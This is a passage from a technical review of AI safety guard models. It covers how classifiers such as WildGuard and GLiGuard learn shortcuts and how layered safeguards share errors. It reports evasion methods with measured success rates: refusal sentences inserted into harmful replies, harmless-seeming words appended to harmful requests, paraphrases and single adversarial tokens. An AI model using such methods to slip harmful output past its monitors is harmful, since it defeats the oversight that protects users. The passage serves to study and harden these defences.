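A guard that checked only whether the reply is a refusal would get 89% of these WildGuardMix labels and 93% of the GR-Train labels right. In GR-Train, 87.4% of the harmless replies are refusals, compared with 0.55% of the harmful ones, so by Bayes' rule a refusal multiplies the odds that a reply is harmless by about 158.

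The labels are correct, because a plain refusal is harmless. But recognising a refusal is much easier than judging whether instructions would hurt someone, and training rewards both equally when they lead to the same answer. They lead to different answers when a reply contains an apology followed by harmful instructions, as in the last row of the medicines table, and WildGuardMix has no examples of that.

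### Nine guards and a refusal sentence

Feng and colleagues inserted refusal sentences into the harmful replies in WildGuardTest and the AEGIS 2.0 test set, leaving the request and the rest of the reply unchanged. They put each refusal sentence before the reply's first sentence, before the sentence nearest its midpoint, or after its last sentence. The table shows the WildGuardTest results with the refusal sentence at the start. The last column is the flip rate divided by recall.

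| Guard | Recall before | Flip rate, refusals | Flip rate, controls | Share of caught replies lost to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 67.38% | 37.72% | 0.71% | 56% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 74.11% | 21.71% | 4.98% | 29% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 75.53% | 15.96% | 5.67% | 21% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.18% | 18.09% | 4.61% | 28% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.41% | 6.38% | 4.26% | 10% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 76.60% | 8.87% | 4.96% | 12% |
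| Qwen3Guard-8B | 81.21% | 6.03% | 3.90% | 7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.28% | 5.57% | 5.28% | 8% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.89% | 4.93% | 3.55% | 8% |

WildGuard missed more than half of the harmful replies it had previously caught, while the control sentences had almost no effect on it. The two Nemotron guards missed about 5%, barely more than with the controls. They were trained on AEGIS 2.0 or a dataset derived from it. AEGIS 2.0 includes 5,200 synthetic safe replies that go beyond refusing, for example by offering other help, explaining the danger or changing the subject. With more kinds of harmless reply in the data, refusals account for less of the harmless class.

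The order of the guards fits that explanation, but they also differ in base model, size and other ways. The study doesn't compare versions of the same model trained with and without the varied replies. The results for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard are even harder to interpret because their developers haven't disclosed how their training labels are distributed.

Refusals at the end of a reply also flip verdicts, so removing the opening sentence of every reply wouldn't solve the problem. On the AEGIS 2.0 test set, WildGuard's flip rate was 54.82% with the refusal at the start and 59.39% with it at the end. For the smaller Llama Guard 3, it was 8.12% at the start and 39.09% at the end. Using six refusal sentences instead of three raised GuardReasoner-1B's flip rate on WildGuardTest from 21.71% to 28.11%.

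The researchers also cut two of the refusal sentences into pieces and tested each piece on WildGuard. A bare apology flipped the verdict on 7.12% of harmful replies, while the full sentence that began with it flipped 37.72%. A fragment that shared several words with the full sentences but expressed no refusal flipped none. WildGuard therefore seems to respond to the refusal as a whole rather than to single words. It detects refusals, as its developers intended, but a refusal can lead it to misclassify a harmful reply.

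None of the nine guards uses a rule to compute its harm verdict from factors. Five output a refusal label, but separately from the harm verdict. The study shows how strong the shortcut can be in guards that learn the harm label directly, but it doesn't compare them with factor-based guards.

### Keywords in requests

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for shortcuts in how guards judge requests. They scored how strongly each word w goes with each label y in a guard's training data:

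LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log(p(y | w) / p(y))

The logarithm is positive when the word makes the label more likely than usual, and p(w, y) gives more weight to common combinations. In WildGuard's training data, the five items most associated with "safe" were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Safe requests in this data tend to be questions, while harmful ones tend to be orders that begin with words such as "write" or "create".

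They then built prompts from 1 to 100 of the words most associated with harm, in random order. WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard generally flagged more of these prompts as the number of words grew, which didn't happen with randomly chosen words. Both guards should arguably have passed them all, since a jumble of words isn't a request.

The reverse test matters more for security. The researchers appended up to 100 safe-associated words to 683 harmful requests from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals. WildGuard accepted 20 of the requests and NemoGuard accepted 135. Their recall on OR-Bench suggests they would have accepted about 5 and 40, respectively, without the added words. The words therefore got roughly 2% of the requests past WildGuard and 14% past NemoGuard, a much smaller effect than refusal sentences had on WildGuard's judgement of replies.

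Tasawong and colleagues argue that guards do badly when the keywords shift. Safe requests in OR-Bench contain about twice as many harm-associated words as safe-associated ones, and WildGuard's precision there is only 39.9%. Its precision is 98.4% on XSTest, where the safe requests resemble WildGuard's training data. But the harmful requests in XSTest also contain more safe-associated words (36.2%) than harm-associated ones (13.5%), and WildGuard still catches 91.5% of them, whereas a guard that mainly counted keywords would miss most of them.

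They also tried to remove the effect of keywords without retraining. They shuffled the words of each request, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the vocabulary, then subtracted part of WildGuard's score for the shuffled text from its score for the original. At the strongest setting for harm-associated words, average precision rose from 69.2% to 75.0%, but recall fell from 93.6% to 86.3%. Some of those words are real evidence of harm, so discounting them also removes correct verdicts.

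### Paraphrases of replies

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested guard models with paraphrases instead of starting from a suspected cue. They had a small Qwen model answer prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic language, then paraphrase its answers and discard any paraphrases that changed the meaning. They ran the remaining paraphrases through two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma, and counted an answer as flipped if any paraphrase changed the label.

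The verdict flipped for fewer than 1% of the replies that a guard had confidently judged safe, and for between 36% and 75% of those it had confidently judged unsafe, depending on the guard. The second range probably rests on few replies, because three of the six values are exactly 50.00, 60.00 and 75.00, which would be unlikely in a large sample. Some of those flips might also be correct, since a model that writes politely may soften a toxic sentence when rewriting it, and a 4-billion-parameter judge could miss the difference.

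### From a correlation to a shortcut

A word can correlate with a label even if the guard doesn't use it, and if a paraphrase changes the guard's verdict, that doesn't show which feature caused the change. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a procedure for finding a pattern and then testing whether a classifier depends on it.

A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. Software then tests whether the pattern occurs with a label more often than expected by chance, and repeats the test on held-out data.

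Patterns that pass both tests are still only correlations. The next step is to examine texts where the pattern is present but points to the wrong label. A classifier that relies on the pattern will choose that wrong label unusually often.

For the patterns that remain, GPT-4o makes the smallest edit that removes the pattern without changing the right answer. The line of code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The effect on the classifier is

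Δp = p(associated label | edited text) − p(associated label | original text)

The pattern counts as a shortcut if the average Δp is clearly below zero.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Of ten patterns that correlated with a label, the classifier BERT relied on nine and its successor RoBERTa on six. One pattern had an odds ratio of about 10, a strong correlation, but neither model relied on it. On two sets of film reviews, the classifier relied on none of the 13 patterns that passed the correlation test and were common enough to edit out.

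In a manual check of 100 of the edits, 94 had preserved the right answer. The procedure can find only patterns that fit in a line of code, so it would miss a shortcut based on tone or topic. An edit can also change more than its target. The experiments used general text classifiers, so they don't show which shortcuts guards use.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied only the correlation steps to RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot replies, and found that apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 in the safety questions. They tested no model on that data, so the finding is only a correlation. The link between refusing and being harmless in GR-Train is even stronger, with an odds ratio of about 1,250, but the insertion test and its controls are what demonstrate that the refusal cue is a shortcut. The test adds the cue instead of removing it because cutting the refusal from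 a plain refusal would leave almost nothing.

### The same shortcut inside a factor

Suppose a developer replaces WildGuard's harm label for replies with a narrower factor S, which is 1 if the reply gives steps for causing harm. A classifier for S could learn the same shortcut, because WildGuardMix would still have almost no refusals with S = 1.

The attributes in Koh and colleagues' bird data appeared against several backgrounds, but in WildGuardMix harmful steps almost never appear alongside a refusal. The factor I, which records user intent, is better protected because its classifier can read only the request, so a refusal inserted into the reply would not affect it. But under the medicines rule, S is the factor that should keep the verdict unsafe when a reply both refuses and gives instructions.

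In the refusal-cue study, inserting a refusal at the start of harmful replies changed one named factor, the refusal label, from "complies" to "refuses" for 51.52% of them with WildGuard and 13.45% with Qwen3Guard-8B. Whether that is an error depends on how the factor is defined. R in the medicines example records whether the reply contains a refusal, so its new value would be correct. But WildGuard's label records whether the reply is a refusal, and a reply that goes on to comply isn't one. The damage to a computed verdict would depend on whether the rule can mark a reply safe because of a refusal.

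The refusal label is also a poor warning sign. When an inserted refusal sentence flipped WildGuard's harm verdict, the refusal label also changed in 61.6% of cases, compared with only 18.6% for Qwen3Guard-8B. In the remaining cases, checking the refusal label would not alert a reviewer to the sentence's effect on the verdict.

#### Intent and vocabulary

Intent classifiers also learn shortcuts. *The Illusion of Intent* examines linear probes that detect malicious intent from a language model's internal activations. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random malicious request above a random benign one. The probes' AUROC was a perfect 1.0, but it fell below 0.10 when the most predictive words were removed.

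That result supports the claim that the probes relied on keywords, but the score is oddly low. A probe left without useful evidence would score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means the probes ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order, so the remaining words must have pushed their scores the wrong way. The way the test removed words might have contributed. The paper proposes training on pairs of requests that share vocabulary but differ in intent, and reports a substantial improvement in a preliminary pilot.

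*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar fault in probes that monitor a model while it runs. The probes often flagged harmless requests that contained sensitive biological terms. The paper's remedy is to train the probe to gather evidence from several parts of the text before it signals harmful intent. An "intent" factor could fail in the same way on the carer's question if its classifier had learned to react to the word "dangerous".

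#### Judging the reply by the request

A guard can also judge a reply by the request that came before it. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe request and then with an unsafe one. It asked guards to judge only the reply, so the request shouldn't have changed the verdict. The table shows how much the share of "unsafe" verdicts rose when the request was unsafe.

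| Guard | Increase in "unsafe" verdicts, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 42.4 |
| WildGuard | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.8 |
| Granite Guardian | 14.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13.2 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 6.0 |
| NemoGuard | 0.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.0 |

LLaDA-Guard is Lek and colleagues' own guard. NemoGuard and ShieldGemma use separate prompt templates for judging requests and replies, and the researchers credit the templates for the two guards' near-zero results. ShieldGemma's zero is less impressive because two of its three sizes flag few harmful cases on the paper's benchmarks at the default threshold. NemoGuard's result is more useful because it is among the stronger guards on those benchmarks.

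This is some of the best evidence that structure can block a shortcut. It supports asking a separate question for each factor, as a factor-based guard already does. It doesn't test a verdict rule, because both guards still learn the answer to each question directly.

### Correct verdicts from wrong factors

A factor-based guard can also give the right verdict for every training case while its factors are wrong. Researchers who study neuro-symbolic models, which combine learned classifiers with logical rules, call this a reasoning shortcut. It arises when the factor classifiers learn only from whether the final verdict was right. The factors are identifiable if only their intended values fit that training signal, but often other values fit too.

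Two factors from the medicines example are I, which is 1 if the user means harm, and C, which is 1 if the chatbot complies. The rule is that an exchange is unsafe if both are 1. Suppose training produces a classifier labelled "I" that actually detects compliance and one labelled "C" that detects intent.

| Exchange | True I | True C | Predicted I | Predicted C | Verdict either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
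| Carer, refused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Safe |
| Carer, answered | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Safe |
| Poisoner, refused | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Safe |
| Poisoner, answered | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Unsafe |

Every verdict is correct, so the verdict loss is at its minimum. But the guard records that the carer, who got an answer, means harm and that the poisoner, whom the chatbot refused, does not. If a reviewer corrected only the carer's I from 1 to 0, her record would be I = 0 and C = 0, which would wrongly mean that the chatbot refused her.

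The swap is one of many ways to fit the verdicts. The unsafe combination has to map to itself, but each of the three safe combinations can map to any of the three, because all of them give the verdict "safe". That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible assignments of factor values, and only one is right in every row.

Restricting what each classifier can read helps a lot. If the classifier for I reads only the request and the classifier for C depends only on what the reply does, neither can substitute for the other. If the training data also includes all four exchanges, only the intended assignment fits it. But if every training request were harmful, a classifier for I that always output 1 would fit perfectly.

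Whether named factors prevent shortcuts also depends on the rule that combines them into a verdict. Suppose a developer is grading the chatbot and counts an exchange as a mistake when the chatbot answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, which is whenever I and C are equal. Even if the two factors have separate inputs, two assignments fit the verdicts, the intended one and one that reverses both factors. A guard that learns the reversed assignment gets every verdict right even though both of its factors are always wrong.

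A single exchange with labelled factors would be enough to rule out that reversal or to expose the swap in the table. Real classifiers make messier mistakes and need more labels, but labelled factors help in the same way. The risk is greatest when a developer saves money by training the factors only on verdict labels. SafetyAnalyst's models learned from example trees, and R²-Guard uses classifiers that already predict its categories, so neither guard relies on verdict labels to define its factors.

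Factor labels reduce shortcut learning only if they are accurate. Debole and colleagues' face models, which learned from poor machine-made labels, also gave good final answers while predicting the attributes inaccurately. Information about the verdict can also leak through a factor's score and hide this fault.

### Remedies that don't need factors

The most direct way to remove the refusal shortcut would be to add training replies that refuse and then cause harm. GR-Train has only 114 of these among its 19,750 refusals, which was evidently too few. The results for the two Nemotron guards suggest that more varied safe replies also help. Both remedies change the training data, so a developer could use them for a classifier of S as easily as for an end-to-end guard.

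#### Switching off a few components

Feng and colleagues also repaired guards after training. They attached an on-off switch to each attention head and each feed-forward neuron in a guard, and left the learned weights unchanged. They trained the switches on up to 300 cases where a refusal sentence had flipped the verdict, plus up to 150 ordinary refusals and compliant replies.

The training aims for the components that stay on to reproduce the guard's correct behaviour, and for the components that are off to reproduce the shortcut when run on their own. A penalty keeps the second group small. The developer then permanently disables that group, which ranged from 0.7% to 8.6% of the components.

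They did this for the seven guards other than the Nemotron pair. On WildGuardTest, the average flip rate with the refusal at the start fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, and WildGuard's fell from 37.72% to 2.85%. The switches were trained only on refusals at the start of a reply, but the average also fell from 12.17% to 2.82% for refusals at the end. On BeaverTails, which wasn't used to train the switches, the average fell from 17.00% to 4.00%. GuardReasoner-1B improved least on WildGuardTest, from 21.71% to 11.70%.

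Average F1 on WildGuardTest barely changed, from 75.26 to 74.96, but the guards became more likely to flag replies. For the smaller Llama Guard 3, recall rose from 64.18% to 77.30% while F1 fell slightly, which implies that precision fell from about 70% to 56%. WildGuard's precision fell from about 87% to 81%. Some of the reduction in flips may therefore come from the guards labelling more replies "harmful" in general. The main tests also reuse the three refusal sentences from training, so a differently worded refusal might still flip the verdict.

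The repair also worked on a named factor, WildGuard's refusal label. Inserted refusals changed that label for 51.52% of harmful replies before the repair and 2.93% after it. F1 at recognising ordinary refusals rose from 88.54 to 90.18, so the components that caused the shortcut weren't essential for recognising refusals.

#### Training paraphrases to agree

Pinneri and Louizos fine-tuned guards to give every paraphrase of a reply the same score. The loss is the average distance between each paraphrase's score and a shared target, so the method needs no human labels. The choice of target matters, because training towards the mean score made guards drift towards calling everything safe and lowered their accuracy on BeaverTails, even though their verdicts changed less often between paraphrases.

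The researchers therefore chose the target according to how the scores were spread. If most paraphrases look unsafe and a few look much safer, the target stays near the unsafe majority. This reduced flips by about 58% on average and improved accuracy for five of the six guards. They also tested styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk, and report that the gains carried over, though the results were mixed. For the larger Llama Guard 3, flips fell from 58.33% to 37.04% among replies it had confidently judged unsafe, but rose from 6.47% to 10.04% among those it had confidently judged safe. For the larger Granite Guardian, flips among confidently safe replies rose from 18.90% to 26.85%.

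#### Explaining the whole text

LLaDA-Guard replaces the usual training objective. A normal guard reads a text and predicts the label. Lek and colleagues instead give their model a label, hide some of the words and measure how well it can fill them in. For a reply, the score is

s = log p(reply | request, unsafe) − log p(reply | request, safe)

The guard flags the reply if the score s is above zero, which means "unsafe" explains the reply's words better than "safe" does. The model, LLaDA, has 8 billion parameters and can fill in missing words in any order. Every word in the reply affects the score, so the researchers expect the guard to depend less on one telling phrase.

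A refusal sentence could still mislead the guard. If the sentence moves the score 6 units towards "safe" and the harmful instructions after it move it 20 units towards "unsafe", the total is 14 units towards "unsafe" and the guard flags the reply. If the harmful part is one short line worth only 4 units, the total is 2 units towards "safe" and the reply passes. The method would therefore weaken the shortcut's effect in long replies, but the shortcut would remain in the data. Lek and colleagues didn't test inserted refusals. About 71% of LLaDA-Guard's training examples come from AEGIS 2.0, so a good result on such a test might come more from that dataset's varied safe replies than from the new objective.

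The evaluation did include PHTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. LLaDA-Guard correctly passed 87.92% of them, against 80.21% for Qwen3Guard-8B and 77.03% for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 passed more, at 94.80%, but its average F1 on the six benchmarks with both safe and unsafe cases was much lower, at 78.05 against 84.91 for LLaDA-Guard. WildGuard's average F1 was 84.83, so the new objective's advantage over it on those benchmarks is negligible.

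The paper also compares two ways of using the same trained model. Scoring the text under both labels gave an average F1 about 4 points higher than having the model predict the label directly. But the model was trained for the first task, so the comparison doesn't show how well the same base model would do if trained as an ordinary end-to-end guard. The method also needs more computation. By default, LLaDA-Guard evaluates three partly hidden versions of the text under each label, which takes six passes through the model, while an ordinary guard typically needs one.

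## How the rule that combines factors spreads or contains errors

Every factor classifier makes some mistakes, with or without a shortcut, and the verdict rule determines how many of them become wrong verdicts. Under the medicines rule, an exchange is unsafe if the reply gives harmful steps (S = 1), or if the user means harm and the reply contains no refusal (I = 1 and R = 0).

A factor is decisive in a given case if changing it alone would change the verdict. The last column below counts the combinations of the other two factors for which it is decisive.

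| Factor | When it is decisive | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| S | Always, unless I = 1 and R = 0 | 3 of 4 |
| I | When S = 0 and R = 0 | 1 of 4 |
| R | When S = 0 and I = 1 | 1 of 4 |

These counts are a rough guide, because some combinations are much more common than others. In most chatbot exchanges, the question and the answer are both harmless, so all three factors are 0. I and S are decisive in these exchanges, but R is not. If the classifiers for I and S each wrongly output 1 in 3% of them, and their errors are independent, the guard flags 1 − 0.97² = 5.9%. Even if the classifier for R were wrong in half of them, it would add no false alarms.

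### Three detectors and three rules

The trade-off is easiest to see with identical detectors. Suppose three detectors look for the same thing, and each misses 20% of unsafe cases and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, the rule alone produces these differences:

| Rule | Unsafe cases missed | Safe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 20% | 3% |
| Any one of three may flag | 0.8% | 8.7% |
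| At least two must flag | 10.4% | 0.26% |
| All three must flag | 48.8% | 0.003% |

If a flag from any one detector is enough, the guard misses an unsafe case only when all three miss it, which happens in 0.2³ = 0.8% of cases. It passes a safe case only when all three pass it, so false alarms rise to 1 − 0.97³ = 8.7%. Requiring all three to flag lowers false alarms but raises misses. All three detectors catch an unsafe case only 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time, so the guard misses the other 48.8%.

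Among 10,000 messages of which 100 are unsafe, the "any" rule would catch about 99 of the unsafe messages and wrongly flag about 864 safe ones. The majority rule would catch about 90 and wrongly flag about 26, so it would catch more unsafe messages than a single detector and flag fewer safe ones.

Named factors usually don't work like three copies of one detector, though. A request about self-harm may concern only the self-harm category, so the fraud and weapons detectors can't make up for a miss. Their false alarms still add up, even when every category is useful. With 14 categories, each with a false-positive rate of 3%, an "any" rule would flag 1 − 0.97¹⁴ = 35% of safe messages and could still miss 20% of the self-harm requests. To keep the total at 3%, each category would need a false-positive rate of about 0.2%, and a threshold that strict would normally raise its miss rate.

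### When errors coincide

All these figures assume independence. If the three detectors always err on the same cases, every rule in the table gives 20% misses and 3% false alarms, and the second and third detectors are worthless. Real detectors fall somewhere between. For two detectors with miss rates p1 and p2, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share of cases that both miss as

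joint misses = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With two detectors that each miss 20%, the joint figure is 4% when ρ = 0, 12% when ρ = 0.5 and 20% when ρ = 1. Even a moderate correlation uses up half of the expected benefit.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often two checks on an AI agent's proposed actions miss the same action, using 560 actions that should be blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, a correlation (ρ) of about 0.43. Pairing one judge with a set of text-matching rules worked much better, even though the rules alone missed 13.4%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

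That contrast suggests that combining detectors built in different ways helps more than combining two similar ones. But the rules had an advantage, because their developers had tuned them on one of the three test collections and patched them after seeing failures in another. On the third collection, the rules missed 52.9%, and their errors were no longer close to independent of the judges' errors.

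Yang also found that a detector's own accuracy is a poor guide to how much it adds to other detectors. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth, but it caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. So in a factor-based guard, improving the classifier for one factor may not improve the verdict if other factors already catch the same cases.

Separate models can still make correlated errors, because some cases are hard for every detector. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around one chatbot, including a guard model, classifiers that read the chatbot's activations and a text filter. As a baseline, they ran the same attack twice on the unprotected chatbot, and the outcomes had a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards was clearly more correlated than that. Accounting for how readily the chatbot answered each harmful request removed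 71% of the association among pairs that didn't include the guard model.

They also compared the complete set of safeguards with an estimate built from separate measurements of each one. The estimate was that the set would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but the set actually refused 83%. A developer who measures each factor separately and multiplies the results could badly misjudge the finished guard.

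Software engineering has long had the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes Knight and Leveson's test of programs that different people wrote independently from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The paper also cites a newer experiment with code from twelve language models, where a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent errors.

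### One encoder, many factors

GLiGuard is a good place to study this, because it predicts all its factors with one small network and then applies fixed rules. Fastino Labs, its developer, published the results below in *GLiGuard* in May 2026, and they have the usual limits of a developer's own tests. The guard has 0.3 billion parameters and reaches its verdict in five steps:

1. Software writes the list of questions and their possible labels in front of the text. The labels include safe and unsafe, refusal and compliance, 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies, with an extra "benign" label for harm and for jailbreaks.
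2. The encoder reads the labels and the text together in a single pass and produces one vector (a list of numbers) for each label.
3. A small two-layer network turns each vector into a score. The same network scores every label.
4. For a question with one right answer, the guard takes the label with the highest score. For harm categories and jailbreak strategies, it keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.5, or the most probable label if none reaches 0.5.
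5. Fixed overrides combine the answers. A request is unsafe if the guard predicts any harm category or jailbreak strategy other than "benign", whatever the safety label is. A reply is safe if the guard predicts a refusal.

The single pass makes GLiGuard fast. It took 26 milliseconds on short texts, compared with 426 for Qwen3Guard-8B. But it also means the factors can err together, partly because every label's vector depends on the same encoding of the text. If the encoder misrepresents a sentence, that error can affect every label. For example, GLiGuard passed a question about aiming for large vehicles to "take out more cars", which has no obvious harm keyword. An override could help only if at least one factor detected the harmful meaning.

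The training labels add a second link between the factors' errors. GLiGuard learned from WildGuardMix's training data, which has no labels for GLiGuard's harm categories or jailbreak strategies. Fastino Labs had GPT-4.1 supply them, but only for texts already marked unsafe. Safe texts automatically received "benign" labels. If WildGuardMix wrongly labels a request safe, GLiGuard therefore learns the same mistake for safety, harm category and jailbreak strategy.

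None of this makes the factors identical. Each label has its own vector, so one can respond to a detail that another overlooks.

### What GLiGuard's overrides add

Fastino Labs switched the overrides for requests on and off without retraining the guard. The table shows F1.

| Rule | OpenAI Moderation | AEGIS 2.0 | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
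| Safety label only | 73.0 | 85.7 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.4 | 87.0 |
| With harm categories | 69.0 | 85.2 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| With jailbreak strategies | 70.3 | 84.5 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 87.3 | 87.2 |
| With both | 66.9 | 84.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 87.3 |

The results are as expected under the "any" rule. With all factors, F1 rises from 95.8 to 99.3 on HarmBench but falls from 73.0 to 66.9 on OpenAI Moderation. HarmBench has no safe requests, so recall can be calculated directly from F1. The share of missed requests there falls from about 8% to 1.4%.

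SimpleSafetyTests has no safe requests either. On the three sets that do, the average is 82.0 with the safety label only, 80.6 with harm categories and 79.6 with both overrides. The gain in the overall average, from 87.0 to 87.7 with harm categories, therefore comes from the two sets where flagging more requests can't lower the score. *GLiGuard* uses the harm-category rule for its main results because it had the best average on these same benchmarks, so this choice also slightly inflates those results.

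The HarmBench figures allow a rough check on whether the factors tend to miss the same requests. The safety label alone misses about 8.1% of the requests. Adding harm categories lowers this to 2.0%, and adding jailbreak strategies instead lowers it to 3.0%. If the two factors' errors were independent among the requests the safety label misses, using both would leave 2.0 × 3.0 / 8.1, or about 0.7%. The actual figure is 1.4%, twice as high. HarmBench has only a few hundred requests, so the difference is a handful of cases, but one would expect a shared encoder to raise the figure.

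For replies, only the harm-category override applies. It raised F1 on HarmBench from 88.9 to 91.0 and lowered it by 0.4 to 0.9 points on each of the other three benchmarks, so the average stayed at 82.7.

Some of the false alarms look like keyword errors. GLiGuard flagged "I can also charge people for a newsletter?" as non-violent crime and a question about family gatherings as hate. Fastino Labs argues that many other apparent false alarms are mistakes in the benchmarks, such as a request for a hit man that the dataset labels safe. This is a fair objection to the scores, but it applies to all four rules, so it doesn't obviously favour the overrides.

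### The rule that a refusal makes a reply safe

*GLiGuard* says that its overrides let the additional factors contribute to recall without reducing it, but this is true only of the overrides for harm categories and jailbreak strategies, which can only change "safe" to "unsafe". Because the refusal override can only change "unsafe" to "safe", it can remove false alarms, but it can also lower recall of harmful replies and can never raise it.

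The override makes sense because a guard might flag a reply such as "I won't help you hurt anyone" for mentioning violence. But none of the formulas in the ablation includes the refusal label, so the results don't show how many false alarms the override removes or how many harmful replies it lets through.

Testing the override on ordinary data from the same source probably wouldn't reveal a problem. WildGuardMix labels every refusal of a harmful request harmless, so the override would always be right on that data. It amounts to the same refusal shortcut that WildGuard learned unintentionally from the data, but GLiGuard builds it into the verdict as an explicit rule.

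Some replies refuse and then comply. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports that these replies were one of the main sources of disagreement between its single verdict and WildGuard's labels. The refusal field could be "yes" even though the reply contained harmful help.

If the refusal label records whether a reply contains a refusal, the override gives the wrong verdict here even when every factor is accurate. If it records whether the whole reply is a refusal, the rule works only if an apology doesn't mislead the classifier. The medicines rule avoids both problems if S is right.

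A developer could fix this without retraining, for example by letting a refusal overrule the safety label but not a predicted harm category. "I won't help you hurt anyone" would then pass if the guard assigned it no harm category, and a refusal followed by instructions for violence would still be labelled unsafe if the guard recognised the violence.

### An illustration with inserted refusals

Nobody appears to have inserted refusal sentences into harmful replies and run them through GLiGuard. But WildGuard, trained on the same source, outputs both a harm label and a refusal label, and Feng and colleagues report how often each one changes. They treat each combination of a harmful reply and one refusal sentence at its start as a separate trial. WildGuard's harm label flipped to harmless in 26.45% of trials, and its refusal label flipped to "refusal" in 33.33%. Since 61.6% of the harm-label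 flips come with a refusal-label flip:

both labels flip = 0.2645 × 0.616 = 16.3%

at least one flips = 26.45% + 33.33% − 16.3% = 43.5%

If the two labels had flipped independently, both would have changed in only 8.8% of trials. The same sentence tends to affect both.

Now suppose that a guard starts with the right labels, "harmful" and "compliance", for every reply. With GLiGuard's kind of override, either label can clear a reply, so the inserted sentence would get 43.5% of the harmful replies through. Under the medicines rule, when the guard recognises that the user means harm, a reply is safe only if it gives no harmful steps and also contains a refusal. Both labels then have to change, so 16.3% would get through. The same calculation for the other guards that output a refusal label gives:

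| Guard | Harm label flips | Both flip | At least one flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 26.5% | 16.3% | 43.5% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 13.5% | 8.9% | 22.2% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 9.9% | 4.1% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 7.0% | 2.4% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 3.1% | 0.6% | 12.4% |

The override would do the most relative damage to Qwen3Guard-8B, the guard with the most robust harm label. Letting a refusal clear the reply would raise the share from 3.1% to 12.4%, because this guard's refusal label is much easier to flip than its harm label.

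These numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. WildGuard flagged only 67.38% of the harmful replies before anyone edited them, and the published rates don't show which ones. If the refusal label flips on a reply that the guard had already passed, the override causes no new miss. This uncertainty affects only the 17% of trials in which the refusal label flips alone, because the harm label can flip to harmless only on a reply that it had flagged. The share that WildGuard newly misses under the override would therefore be between 26.5% and 43.5%, assuming that it hadn't already labelled any of the flagged replies as refusals. Whatever the exact share, the override passes at least as many replies as a rule that requires both labels to clear a reply, because any reply that both labels clear also passes when either one is enough.

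Feng and colleagues' repair made the harm label more stable, and it also helped the refusal label. The share of harmful replies where at least one inserted sentence could flip the refusal label fell from 25.27% to 7.66%, on average across the five guards. This suggests that the two labels rely on some of the same components, which may help explain why they move together. But the researchers trained the repair on the guards' complete outputs, including the refusal label, so some improvement in both labels was to be expected.

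### Guards under altered inputs

Inserted refusals are one of many kinds of alteration. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, evaluated 15 guards on inputs altered to avoid detection. Simple changes were enough to evade most of the guards. Adding a single token chosen to evade detection succeeded 44.5% of the time on average.

The abstract names none of the 15 guards and gives no separate result for factor-based ones, so these findings don't favour either design. They do show how much the correlation between errors matters. If one alteration misled each of three factors 44.5% of the time, an "any" rule would miss 8.8% of the unsafe cases with independent errors and 44.5% with identical ones. An attacker will look for an alteration that misleads all the factors at once, and a shared encoder probably makes one easier to find.

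A second evaluation from the same year does list its guards. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards on more than 100,000 examples that they generated from about 150 real policies. (The benchmark is unrelated to the multilingual guard PolyGuard.) They conclude that all 19 remain vulnerable to optimised attacks. Neither SafetyAnalyst nor R²-Guard was tested, so the evaluation doesn't show how well a guard with an elaborate verdict rule would resist such attacks.

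The list does include commercial services that score a fixed set of harm categories, and a developer can combine those scores with an "any" rule. Two of these services, Azure's content-safety service and OpenAI's older text-moderation service, had a recall of 0% on the finance examples, probably because their categories didn't include financial misconduct. IBM's smaller Granite Guardian reached 86%. Combining the category scores differently wouldn't help detect a harm that no category covers.

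### Changing only the connections

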